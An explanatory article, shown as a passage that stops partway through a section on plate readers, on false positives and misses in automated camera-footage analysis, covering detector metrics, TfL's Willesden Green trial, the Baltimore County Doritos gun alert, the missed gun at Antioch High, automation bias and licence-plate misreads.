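# False identifications in the automated analysis of camera footage

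## How camera footage is turned into an automated report

Automated video analysis uses software to find and report people, vehicles, animals, objects or events in camera footage. Police forces, railways, schools, parking authorities, householders and ecologists all use it, largely because cameras produce more footage than anyone can watch. In British policing, according to the College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing*, viewing CCTV by hand is slow and laborious, and object recognition tools could save officers' time.

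A false identification, or false positive, is a report of something that was not there, or of the wrong thing. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report a real object or event. Both can come from ordinary faults, such as a dirty lens or a wrong setting. These faults differ from deliberate attacks, in which someone designs a pattern or signal to mislead the software.

### One frame, from lens to archive

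A frame is one still image from a camera's stream. In this example, a frame from a platform camera shows a man walking past at dusk with a rolled-up umbrella under his arm.

The lens focuses light from the scene, and dirt, rain or low sun can hide the outline of an object such as an umbrella before any software runs. The sensor then turns the light into a set of numbers for each pixel. Poor light makes these numbers noisier, and a long exposure blurs anything that moves. An image processor in the camera adjusts colour, brightens shadows and sharpens edges, which can create false outlines or remove real texture. Raw video is too large to send, so an encoder compresses it by discarding detail that viewers seldom miss. Heavy compression can reduce a thin dark object against a dark coat to a few uniform blocks.

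The remaining footage goes to the detector, a trained model that marks where objects are in an image and assigns each a category and a confidence score. The detector may put an umbrella in the wrong category or miss it entirely. The software reports only detections that score above a threshold. If an operator sets the threshold too low, the report will include weak guesses, and if it is too high, the report will leave out correct detections.

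A tracker links the detections in successive frames into one path for each person, so that the system counts each person once and can time how long they stay. When two people cross, the tracker may swap their paths or start a new one, which resets the timer. The system then applies a rule, such as "a person on this bench for more than ten minutes", or checks a database, such as a list of wanted number plates. A correct detection still produces a false report if the rule does not suit the place or the database entry is out of date.

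If the rule is met or the comparison finds a match, the system sends an alert to a person or another system so that someone may act on it. Alerts can arrive late, go to the wrong recipient or never be sent. In human verification, a person checks the alert before anyone acts on it, but a hurried person may accept the label without studying the picture. Finally, the system stores a record. If the record includes the alert but not the result of the check, nobody can count the errors afterwards.

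Mistakes made early in this process carry through to the later steps. In *The Limits of AI in Video Forensic Search* (Wilson, 2026), Hans Kahler of the security firm Brivo says that investigators who search old footage with such tools are searching the data that the analytics produced, not the video itself. Chris Garner of Salient Systems, another vendor, adds that customers tend to blame the search tool when the camera failed to detect something. Both men sell equipment, but their point does not rest on their word alone, because a search for "backpack" cannot return a backpack that the detector labelled "handbag".

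### How a detector works

Developers train a detector on photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. Training adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers until its boxes and names closely match the human ones. The model learns whatever regularities the photographs contain, including accidental ones. Matt Cirnigliaro of the camera maker IQSIGHT gave Wilson the example of a model whose training pictures show footballs only on green grass, and which then fails on blue turf. Developers also often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its images, and some turn the copies upside down. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *RF-DETR* that a person detector for a self-driving car should not be trained on upside-down copies, because it could then mark reflections in puddles as people.

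For each object, the detector outputs a bounding box (a rectangle given by four numbers), a category and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score can be read as the probability that the detection is right only if a check against real footage shows that the two match, for instance that about 80 in every 100 detections with a score near 0.8 are correct.

To judge whether a box is in the right place, engineers use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. If the shift is only 20 pixels, the IoU is 0.67. By a common convention, a detection counts as correct if its category is right and its IoU with the human-drawn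 box is at least 0.5.

IoU is also used to remove duplicates. Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for one object, which are then filtered by non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats the process with the highest-scoring box that is left. A threshold that is too low can reduce two people standing close together to one detection, while one that is too high can leave two detections of the same person. Details of this step can change a detector's accuracy. Robinson and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of two popular detectors, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, and suspect that the developers tested them with one form of NMS and released them with another.

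Newer designs avoid non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate detections. Their training pairs each real object with exactly one output and penalises the extras, so duplicates rarely appear. The detector family in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) can run with or without NMS.

Most detectors in cameras have a fixed list of categories, usually without one for unfamiliar objects. For every candidate box, the model computes a score for each category on the list. If an object doesn't belong to any of them, the detector either reports it as a listed category that scores above the threshold or, if none does, omits it from the output. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that researchers most often use to train and compare detectors, has 80 categories. They include bicycle, skateboard, umbrella and knife, but not gun, wheelchair or scooter. A detector with only COCO's categories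 can report a scooter as a bicycle, as a skateboard or not at all.

Open-vocabulary detectors loosen this limit by accepting the name of the object to look for as text. They build on vision-language models, which take images or video and produce text about them. Robinson and colleagues find that these detectors are strong on common categories such as cars and pedestrians, but weak on objects and kinds of image that were rare in their training. The detectors are also slow. In the same tests, one of them, GroundingDINO, took about 428 milliseconds per image, against 17 for the largest version of the researchers' own fixed-list detector, although GroundingDINO ran on less optimised software.

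### What current detectors achieve

Object detectors are usually evaluated by their average precision (AP) on COCO. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Researchers rank a detector's boxes by confidence score, work down the list, and record the precision at each level of recall. AP is the average of those values. They repeat this for every category at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and average the results, so an AP of 60 does not mean that 60% of detections are correct.

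Robinson and colleagues report an average precision of 60.1 for the largest RF-DETR model and believe it is the first detector above 60 that is fast enough for live video. If an IoU of 0.5 counts as a match, the model reaches 78.5. It scores 76.2 on large objects but only 43.2 on small ones, which are under about 32 by 32 pixels. A phone or a handgun across a ticket hall can easily be that small in the image. Lighter models, which suit cheap hardware inside or near a camera, do worse. None of the six listed in *Ultralytics YOLO26* exceeds 30.4 on small objects. Among the large models, a comparison in *YOLO26* (2026) puts RF-DETR at 59.9, DEIM-D-FINE-X at 56.5 and the largest YOLO26 at 56.3.

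These figures can't be used to predict how often a particular camera will raise a false alarm, partly because AP summarises performance over all thresholds, while an alarm system runs at one. In the same comparison, *YOLO26* also lists F1, which combines precision and recall, and gives 15.3% for the leading detector. This value is probably so low because the count included boxes with very low scores, which a working system would discard.

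COCO's images also differ from footage of a station or a school corridor. Robinson and colleagues argue that developers have tuned recent detectors to COCO at the expense of other footage, and they tested this on 100 varied image sets. The detector D-FINE beats its predecessor RT-DETR by six points on COCO (55.0 against 49.0), but on the hundred sets its lead shrinks to one point, and under the looser IoU requirement it falls slightly behind. Accuracy can also be lost when a detector is moved from the laboratory to a device. To gain speed, engineers often convert a model to a shorter number format. A naive conversion cut D-FINE's score from 55.1 to 0.5 until the researchers changed the export code. They add that published work often reports speed measured in the short format and accuracy measured in the long one, which would hide such a loss.

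### Thresholds and rare events

For an alarm the quantity of most interest is usually precision:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the detector and just as much on the base rate, which is how often the target appears in the footage. Suppose that a network of cameras records one million sightings of people a day, and that one of those sightings is of a person carrying a gun. The detector has a recall of 0.9 and makes one false positive per 100,000 sightings. The 999,999 sightings without a gun produce about 10 false alerts a day, while the one with a gun produces, on average, 0.9 true alerts. Precision is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10), or about 8%, which means that roughly eleven alerts in twelve are false.

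The same detector's precision depends on how common guns are. If 100 of the million sightings were guns, it would give 90 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 90%. If a gun appeared once every hundred days, which is still frequent for most buildings, precision would drop below 0.1%. Gun detectors in schools work at similar or lower base rates.

Raising the threshold removes false positives but also some true detections. The figures below extend the example with invented values, so only the direction of the change applies generally.

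| Threshold | Recall | False positives | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| As above | 0.90 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Higher | 0.60 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.60 | 38% |

At the highest threshold, most alerts are still false and the system misses four in ten guns. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more guns, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better detector, better images or a second check, normally by a person, can reduce both errors at once.

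Two accurate descriptions of the same face-matching result can differ widely. British Transport Police has been testing live facial recognition at stations, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says in Professional Security's *Facial Recognition on London Underground* that this year's trials checked over half a million faces and gave one alert, a misidentification. She calls that a 100 per cent fail rate, which is correct as a statement about precision because the only alert was wrong. But on the same figures the false positive rate is below one in 500,000, which a supplier could fairly call very low. A single alert is also too little evidence to estimate the system's precision in longer use.

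### The whole chain at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, tested automated analysis of camera footage at Willesden Green, an Underground station on the Jubilee line, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* says the idea was to connect the station's existing cameras to AI software that would detect anything from discarded coffee cups to threats to life. TfL reported the results in its *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* (PoC means proof of concept). Virgin Media O2 supplied the system, and its partner Integration Wizards supplied the analytics. TfL chose 11 of 77 possible uses, including detecting people on the track, falls, weapons, unattended bags and fare evasion.

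The cameras were analogue and about 20 years old. Because of their image quality, TfL had to draw "regions of interest" for most uses, and a fall or an intrusion outside these regions was unlikely to trigger an alert. Direct sunlight and hard shadows across the benches spoiled some detections. A processing unit in the station analysed an image from each camera every tenth of a second. With 24 cameras running all day, that is about 21 million images a day, so an error in one image per million would produce about 20 errors a day before any tracker or rule filtered them.

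Equipment failures were hard to notice from the office. One of the unit's two graphics processors stopped working, and for a few days events that should have triggered alerts did not appear on the dashboard. To a supervisor, this would have looked like a quiet station. The system also went offline for several days when a SIM card reached its data limit. The month before launch, the encoder sent frames in bursts, around 4 million in ten minutes instead of the roughly 330,000 TfL expected, and the overload stopped processing. TfL's team later built reports showing which cameras were online and how many frames they delivered.

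When a rule fired, supervisors received an alert on an iPad or desktop computer, with images in which software had blurred the faces. They could press a button to mark the alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. The system produced over 44,000 alerts in the year. About 19,000 went to staff in real time, some 55 a day, and the other 25,000 were used only for statistics. These counts include the team's own rehearsals, such as one in which a police firearms officer walked through the closed station with a machete and a handgun. Six of the alerts were for weapons. Since TfL knew of no real weapon incident, those six presumably came from rehearsals, and the year's data don't show how the detector performs on a real weapon.

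Several of the errors came from the categories the system was meant to detect. The model for bicycles and e-scooters could not distinguish an unfolded bike from what TfL terms a "normal bike", or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. It generated 644 alerts, many of them false, and the team switched it off after some months. TfL had too little training footage of aggression, so it used raised arms as a substitute, which produced 66 alerts in a year with no reported assaults on staff.

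In other alerts, the system detected what was in the image correctly but misinterpreted the situation. The fare-evasion detector flagged people who followed closely behind another passenger through a gate, which during school travel hours included children with their parents. The team therefore excluded anyone shorter than the gate, so the detector also stopped flagging children who slip through behind a stranger. At the platform ends, the system reported an intruder each time a train terminated and its driver walked through the gate, so TfL removed one of the gates from the rule. The litter detector was "very accurate", but the team disabled it because staff found it so tiresome.

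TfL states that staff acknowledged over 60% of the system's alerts and recorded only 1% as invalid. This does not mean that 99% of the alerts were correct, because staff gave no verdict on nearly four in ten. For the safeguarding alerts, which covered people lingering on benches or standing over the yellow line, staff acknowledged only 36%. Use of the dashboard was voluntary. Some supervisors responded hours or days late, and the team later set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour.

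The 1% is also hard to reconcile with the bicycle results. If it refers to the 19,000 alerts sent to staff, it amounts to 190 alerts, and supervisors would have exceeded that by marking a third of the 644 bicycle and scooter alerts as invalid. Either they left most of those bicycle and scooter alerts unmarked or they filed them under "valid, no action required".

Fare evasion, the largest category with over 26,000 alerts, had no routine human check. Revenue staff were meant to review each alert, but on some days there were more than 300, and TfL set the system to acknowledge them automatically, citing the volume and the "high accuracy in detections". TfL gives no figure for that accuracy or for recall. The team did watch hours of recordings to find evaders that the software had missed, and retrained the model on them. The number of alerts then rose sharply, which suggests that the earlier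 version had missed many. An alert alone was not enough for a prosecution, because the evidence had to come from witness statements by staff.

TfL planned to delete the images behind ordinary alerts after 14 days but keep the alert data for four years. Reviewers can compare an alert with its image only until the image is deleted. After that, nobody can identify a false positive they missed, and it remains in the trend figures.

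Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms* describes a later, narrower TfL trial at Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station, where the software looks only for objects on the rails. Police use of object recognition does not yet have common measures. The College of Policing began an evaluation in three forces in January 2026, partly to develop standard measures that later evaluations can share.

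## A gun detector that flagged a student with a bag of chips

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of Cool Ranch Doritos. Three safety officials looked at the alert and cancelled it within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later police officers arrived, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him.

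The detector, Gun Detect, is made by the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms and does not use facial recognition. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who pass them on to the school's security personnel. School officials then decide whether to involve the police. Omnilert claims to serve more than 600 schools in 50 districts. Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024.

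### From the alert to the handcuffs

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed a year later. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The system issues an alert |
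| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a county police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

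Allen was waiting with his friends for a ride home from football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished the chips and put the bag in his pocket some minutes before the police arrived. The students allege that at least six police cars came and that officers ordered all four of them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers detained four students but searched only one. The police did not find a gun.

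The description of the threat became more certain as it passed from person to person. The detector reported a possible firearm. The principal wrote to the school officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes reporting by Ars Technica. By the time the first patrol car arrived, the officers were looking for a person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the students also allege the officers had the picture of Allen and did not look at it before drawing their guns.

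### What the detector responded to

Omnilert and the state have given different explanations of the error. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. He added that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even those who know it is not one. Omnilert declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy. The police showed it to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

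Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector concluded that the software had reacted to the movement of Allen's hand, "including its position and angle", and had not identified the bag as a threat. Investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket.

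The two explanations overlap, since both include the way Allen held the bag, but they suggest different remedies. If glare on the foil caused the error, Omnilert could add pictures of shiny packets to its training data. If the hand was enough, a phone, a wallet or a glove in the same position might also set off the detector, and the fault would be much harder to fix. The detector's output doesn't show what triggered an alert, but an engineer could test this by digitally removing the bag from the frame and running the detector again, then doing the same with the hand. The Banner's account of the inspector's report mentions no such experiment.

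The alert had a confidence score of 90%, according to the complaint. This probably did not mean a 90% chance of a gun, given the district's record of alerts, discussed below.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider a person's race or gender and concentrates on a moving object. But the detector could still make more errors with some students than with others, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. To find out, someone would have to compare the rates of false alerts for different groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have involved the police if the students had been white. Testing the software can't answer that question, because it is about the principal's decision.

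### Why small objects in a hand are hard to identify

A handgun seen from a distance takes up few pixels. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip of pavement 12 metres across, each metre takes up 160 pixels and a handgun 18 centimetres long takes up 29. Many detectors shrink the frame before they analyse it, often to a width of 640 pixels, which leaves about 10 pixels for the gun, or perhaps 5 if a hand covers the grip. A folded packet the size of the visible part would also take up 5, and the differences between the two may be no larger than the sensor's noise. That noise is worst after dark, which is when the Kenwood camera was filming, since the sun sets in Baltimore at about 6:20 pm in late October.

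Because the image shows so little of the object, a detector depends heavily on what surrounds it. People in the training pictures hold guns in typical ways, with a bent wrist, closed fingers and something short and dark projecting from the fist. A model that has learned this arrangement can detect a gun that is barely visible, but it can also report a gun when someone is holding something else, because many harmless actions involve the same pose. In *Automatic Handgun Detection with Deep Learning in Video Surveillance Images*, Salido and colleagues (2021) trained three detectors on surveillance images and added information about people's poses, hoping to reduce false positives. Only one of the three improved consistently, and only by around 2%.

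Another approach is to train the software to recognize harmless objects too. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2020), in *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning to identify small objects handled similarly*, collected images of six things that people hold in much the same way: a pistol, a knife, a smartphone, a banknote, a purse and a card. Their software first picked out candidate regions, then passed each one to a second model trained to tell these objects apart. This produced fewer false positives than a single detector for all six, but the improvement depends on someone anticipating the harmless object. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's advertising claim that its product distinguishes guns from "cell phones, hand tools, common office objects and more", which doesn't specifically mention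 snack bags.

Both studies used older detectors, but the newer models that Robinson and colleagues tested still do much worse on small objects than on large ones.

### How the cancellation got lost

Under Baltimore County's procedure, only the Department of School Safety decides whether an alert is real. If its staff validate the alert, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Principals and other administrators receive the same notifications, but only "for awareness". On 20 October the alert went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The cancellation followed as a separate message.

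The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the link, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector noted that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff, and heard from the police that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

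The students' complaint says instead that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the school officer without ever acknowledging the cancellation notice. If so, the notice was already on her phone when she opened the alert, and zooming in could not have hidden its arrival. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, goes further and says that she overrode the cancellation, which implies that she knew of it. She denies knowing. A record of when she opened each message on her phone, if one exists, would largely settle the dispute.

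On either account, the text messages made the mistake easy to make. A cancellation sent by text doesn't replace the alert, so people can still open the first message and see the picture of an apparent gun. An app can mark the alert itself as cancelled, so anyone who opens it sees its current status beside the picture. The inspector recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so everyone views an alert in the same format. He also told the district to review how many people receive alerts, and to train its executives and the county police on the procedure twice a year.

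The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. Officials told the investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector could not verify this because the district produced no attendance logs.

Sending the alert to ten people in the police department did not help either. One of the three officials who cancelled it was a police sergeant, so the department had in effect already dismissed the threat when its own precinct sent cars. But the principal messaged the school officer, who then made an ordinary call to the precinct, and neither step required anyone to check the alert's status.

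Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner. His staff review each alert and, if necessary, send the principal a picture to ask who the student is. Baltimore County's spokesperson would not compare the two procedures but pointed out that her district has many more students. If the gun is real, however, waiting for the review leaves the principal a minute or two less to lock the doors.

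### What "fewer than 1%" measures

According to the inspector's report, the system has 9,500 cameras, while the district had given a figure of more than 7,000. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police.

The lawsuit and press reports such as WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* restate this as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. That may well be close to the truth, given how rare guns are in schools. But the figure measures how often staff called the police, which differs in several ways from the share of alerts that showed a gun.

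In November 2025, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, where they searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025), which relays a local television report. Other alerts that needed no police may have been correct about the object, such as an on-duty officer's pistol or a realistic toy. Stoddard describes contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, yet says that his district has had no false positives, so he evidently does not count such cases as errors. Comparing his district with Baltimore County would mean little unless both used the same definition of a false positive.

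Omnilert's staff also review alerts before they reach the district. If they reject any, the district's count leaves those out, and the detector's own precision is lower than that of the alerts schools receive. The figure also doesn't measure recall, because a gun that the detector misses produces no alert.

Engel puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. He is a lawyer for one side, but his number is at least compatible with "thousands" in two years. At that rate, each of the 9,500 cameras produces only about one false alert every two years, but the safety office receives a picture of an apparent gun every two hours, day and night, and at most one in a hundred warrants calling the police.

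### The claim that the system worked as intended

Shortly after the incident, both Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked properly. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, as saying that it "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert so that people could take a look. Omnilert said its involvement ended once the school system marked the event as resolved.

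A serious argument for this approach is that missing a gun can lead to deaths, while a false alert that trained staff dismiss in two minutes does almost no harm. A designer who accepts that comparison should set the threshold low, expect many false alerts and rely on people to remove them. Omnilert made this argument when the students sued. It told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". On this view, false alerts like the one for the bag of chips are expected, and the harm came from someone who acted outside the procedure, since the reviewers recognised the bag and cancelled the alert. Councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for a review, later said that the district and police had shown him cases in which the system helped to prevent "bad outcomes", although he did not describe them.

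The argument holds for the detector and for the three officials who cancelled the alert, but it is weaker for the rest of the process. Omnilert's monitoring staff verified the image as a probable gun, so the first human check did not catch the error. That check may also have made the error more convincing, since everyone further on received an alert that a person had already approved. In its October update, the district left this check out of its description of the procedure and described the alert as going "immediately" to its own staff.

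The argument also assumes that a false alert does little harm before someone dismisses it, and Baltimore County's settings did not ensure that. According to the complaint, the system was set to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert, without waiting for the safety office. Rogers had told reporters that response personnel get the information only after someone verifies the threat. Fifteen people had a picture of an apparent gun before the district's own staff had made a decision, and any of them could call for help. The principal broke the procedure, but the settings allowed the picture to reach her phone and stay there.

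The claim as Rogers stated it is also almost impossible to refute. If the purpose of the system is to send alerts for people to check, every false alert fulfils it. A testable claim would need figures for how many real guns the detector finds in trials, how many alerts a day the staff can review with care, how often reviewers approve an alert for a harmless object, and how often a cancelled alert still leads to a response. Neither the company nor the district has published any of these for Baltimore County. By November 2026 Omnilert had changed its emphasis, saying that the incident "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

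### How people check machine alerts

The case for a low threshold depends on human verification. Psychologists who study this kind of work use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others without one. The people with the aid missed events that it didn't flag. Some also followed its wrong advice even though it was contradicted by other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable.

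Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that experts, beginners and teams all make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. If they are right, more training will achieve less in Baltimore County than the inspector's other proposals, which change who sees an alert and what appears on the screen.

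Omnilert's monitoring staff work under conditions that favour the bias. They have seconds to judge an image that software has already labelled as a possible gun, often with the suspect area enlarged. If they approve a harmless object, another reviewer can still catch the error, but there may be no second chance to catch a real gun they reject. A cautious reviewer therefore approves doubtful cases. The company still defends the Kenwood image as gun-like, which fits this pattern but does not prove it, since the image may really have been ambiguous.

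The district's reviewers resisted the label, so the bias is not inevitable. They also had a short video, which may be much easier to interpret than a single frame. Long experience of false alerts probably helped them reach the right answer at Kenwood, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real pistol. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Staff who cancel nearly every alert also rarely see a real target, although they look at one marked object instead of searching a whole scene.

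The principal's mistake fits automation bias less well. She doubted the picture and tried to reach the people responsible, but she lacked or overlooked the one fact that mattered, and looking more closely at the image would not have given it to her.

A school district can measure how well its reviewers perform. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags and records whether the operator notices. A district could mix staged footage of guns and harmless objects into its alerts, then count how often reviewers miss a gun and how often they mistake a harmless object for one.

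### A gun that the system missed

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, on 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded at least one other student and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert gun detection system raised no alert before the shooting. School district spokesman Sean Braisted confirmed the next day that it had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

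Braisted attributed the miss to the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that district officials said the gunman had been too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun had not been visible. In a statement accompanying WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company*, Omnilert explained that the district had connected the software to about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. As far as Omnilert knows, the gunman kept the pistol hidden until he reached the cafeteria.

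If the gun was in the picture but too far away, the detector missed it because it appeared too small; doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the pixels. If the gun was outside the picture, no detector could have found it, and the error lay in the choice of cameras. Omnilert points out that the software later raised an alert on the drawn guns of police officers filmed by the same cafeteria camera. That is good evidence that the software was running, but it does not establish where the gunman stood relative to the camera's view, or how the detector performs at his distance. The recording from that camera could show which explanation is right, but the public has only the statements of two parties with an interest in the answer.

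An alert might have changed little. According to Metro Nashville government's *Antioch High School shooting case investigative update*, the gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria. Fraser says that the system detects a visible gun in less than a second, sends the detection to a person to verify and in most cases starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. Even if everything had worked, that response could have begun after the last shot. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, considers this the main objection to the technology, because attackers usually hide a gun until just before they use it. Braisted replied that the system would have helped in attacks like the one at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023, where the attacker walked the halls with a weapon in view. Both can be right, because an attacker who carries a gun openly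 gives the camera much more time to detect it. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, agree that no data yet prove that gun detection software prevents school shootings.

A lower threshold might have detected a distant gun, but it would not have detected one outside the frame. The district responded by adding Omnilert to more cameras and installing scanners from another company, Evolv.

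### The lawsuits

Antonyous Henin, a student whom the Antioch gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) lists his claims, including defective design, misrepresentation and failure to warn. Timothy Pastore, the lawyer who wrote the analysis, thinks failure to warn may matter most, because Omnilert could be liable on that ground even if the software worked as designed. Henin would have to show that the company did not tell schools how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. His complaint cites old versions of Omnilert's website that promised "unparalleled reliability". After the shooting, the company reportedly removed such language and added a notice that false alerts can occur. Pastore says the court may not admit the change as evidence, since the law generally avoids penalising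 companies for improvements made after an accident.

The four Kenwood students filed *Allen v. Omnilert* in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. The defendants are the company, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege an unlawful stop and search by the police, inadequate procedures at the schools, and negligence by Omnilert. No court has ruled on these allegations. Omnilert has apologised to the students and says that it will respond in court, while the school district and the police have declined to comment. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the students' legal team at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating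 cancellations and training staff. As described there, the order would set no standard for the detector's accuracy.

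## Plate readers whose alerts were mostly misreads

A plate reader is a camera system that reads licence plates automatically. Police can search its stored readings for a particular car, or have it compare every passing plate with a hot list, a database of wanted plates, and alert them to any match. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed two years of these alerts and found that most were misreads, in which the software gets at least one character or the issuing state wrong.

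The Roseville Police Department reports on its website that its Flock Safety cameras produced 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies. Of these, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. The department says no misread led to a stop or an arrest. *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (Davis Vanguard, 2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting on the department's internal records, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024.

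At most 29% of the alerts were correct, because 71% were misreads and even a correctly read plate can match an outdated entry on the hot list. This doesn't mean that the cameras misread 71% of all plates, since the great majority of readings never lead to an alert. The department also points out that the figure applies to alerts and not to searches, which its officers use more often. But misreads affect searches too, and they are harder to notice there, because an officer who searches for a plate won't find a car that the software stored under the wrong characters.

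The 1,011 figure may count some cars more than once. The cameras flagged one resident's car at least six times because the software read a 9 on its plate as an 8. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials suspected of causing the problem, but the alerts continued. According to TechSpot, a police supervisor joked about having memorized the plate.

### How software reads a plate

A plate reader needs a sharp picture of a moving car. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, which is more than the thickness of a typical stroke on an American plate. If the car is crossing the camera's view, even an exposure that short blurs the characters. Many readers therefore light the plate with an infrared lamp, since plates reflect light strongly back towards its source. But too much reflected light overexposes the picture and thins or erases the dark characters.

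A detector then draws a box around the plate. If the box is too tight, it cuts off the first or last character. A camera on a pole films the car from above, so the plate appears slanted and squashed. The software stretches it back into a rectangle, which corrects the shape but can't restore detail the camera didn't capture.

Next, a conventional reader cuts the plate into separate characters. One simple method turns the picture into black and white and counts the black pixels in each column. The columns between characters contain almost none, so the software cuts there. Dirt or a shadow can fill a gap and join two characters, and a bolt or the edge of a plate frame can look like an extra 1.

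A classifier scores each piece against every letter and digit and keeps the character with the highest score. The software joins these characters into a string, works out the issuing state from the plate's design, and checks the result against the hot list. Many newer readers avoid bad cuts by reading the whole plate at once, but they still have to choose between similar characters.

If the software passes on only the highest-scoring character for each position, the hot-list comparison doesn't reflect how close the scores were. Suppose a blurred 9 scores 0.51 as an 8 and 0.49 as a 9. The software then looks up an 8, just as it would for a clear image of an 8.

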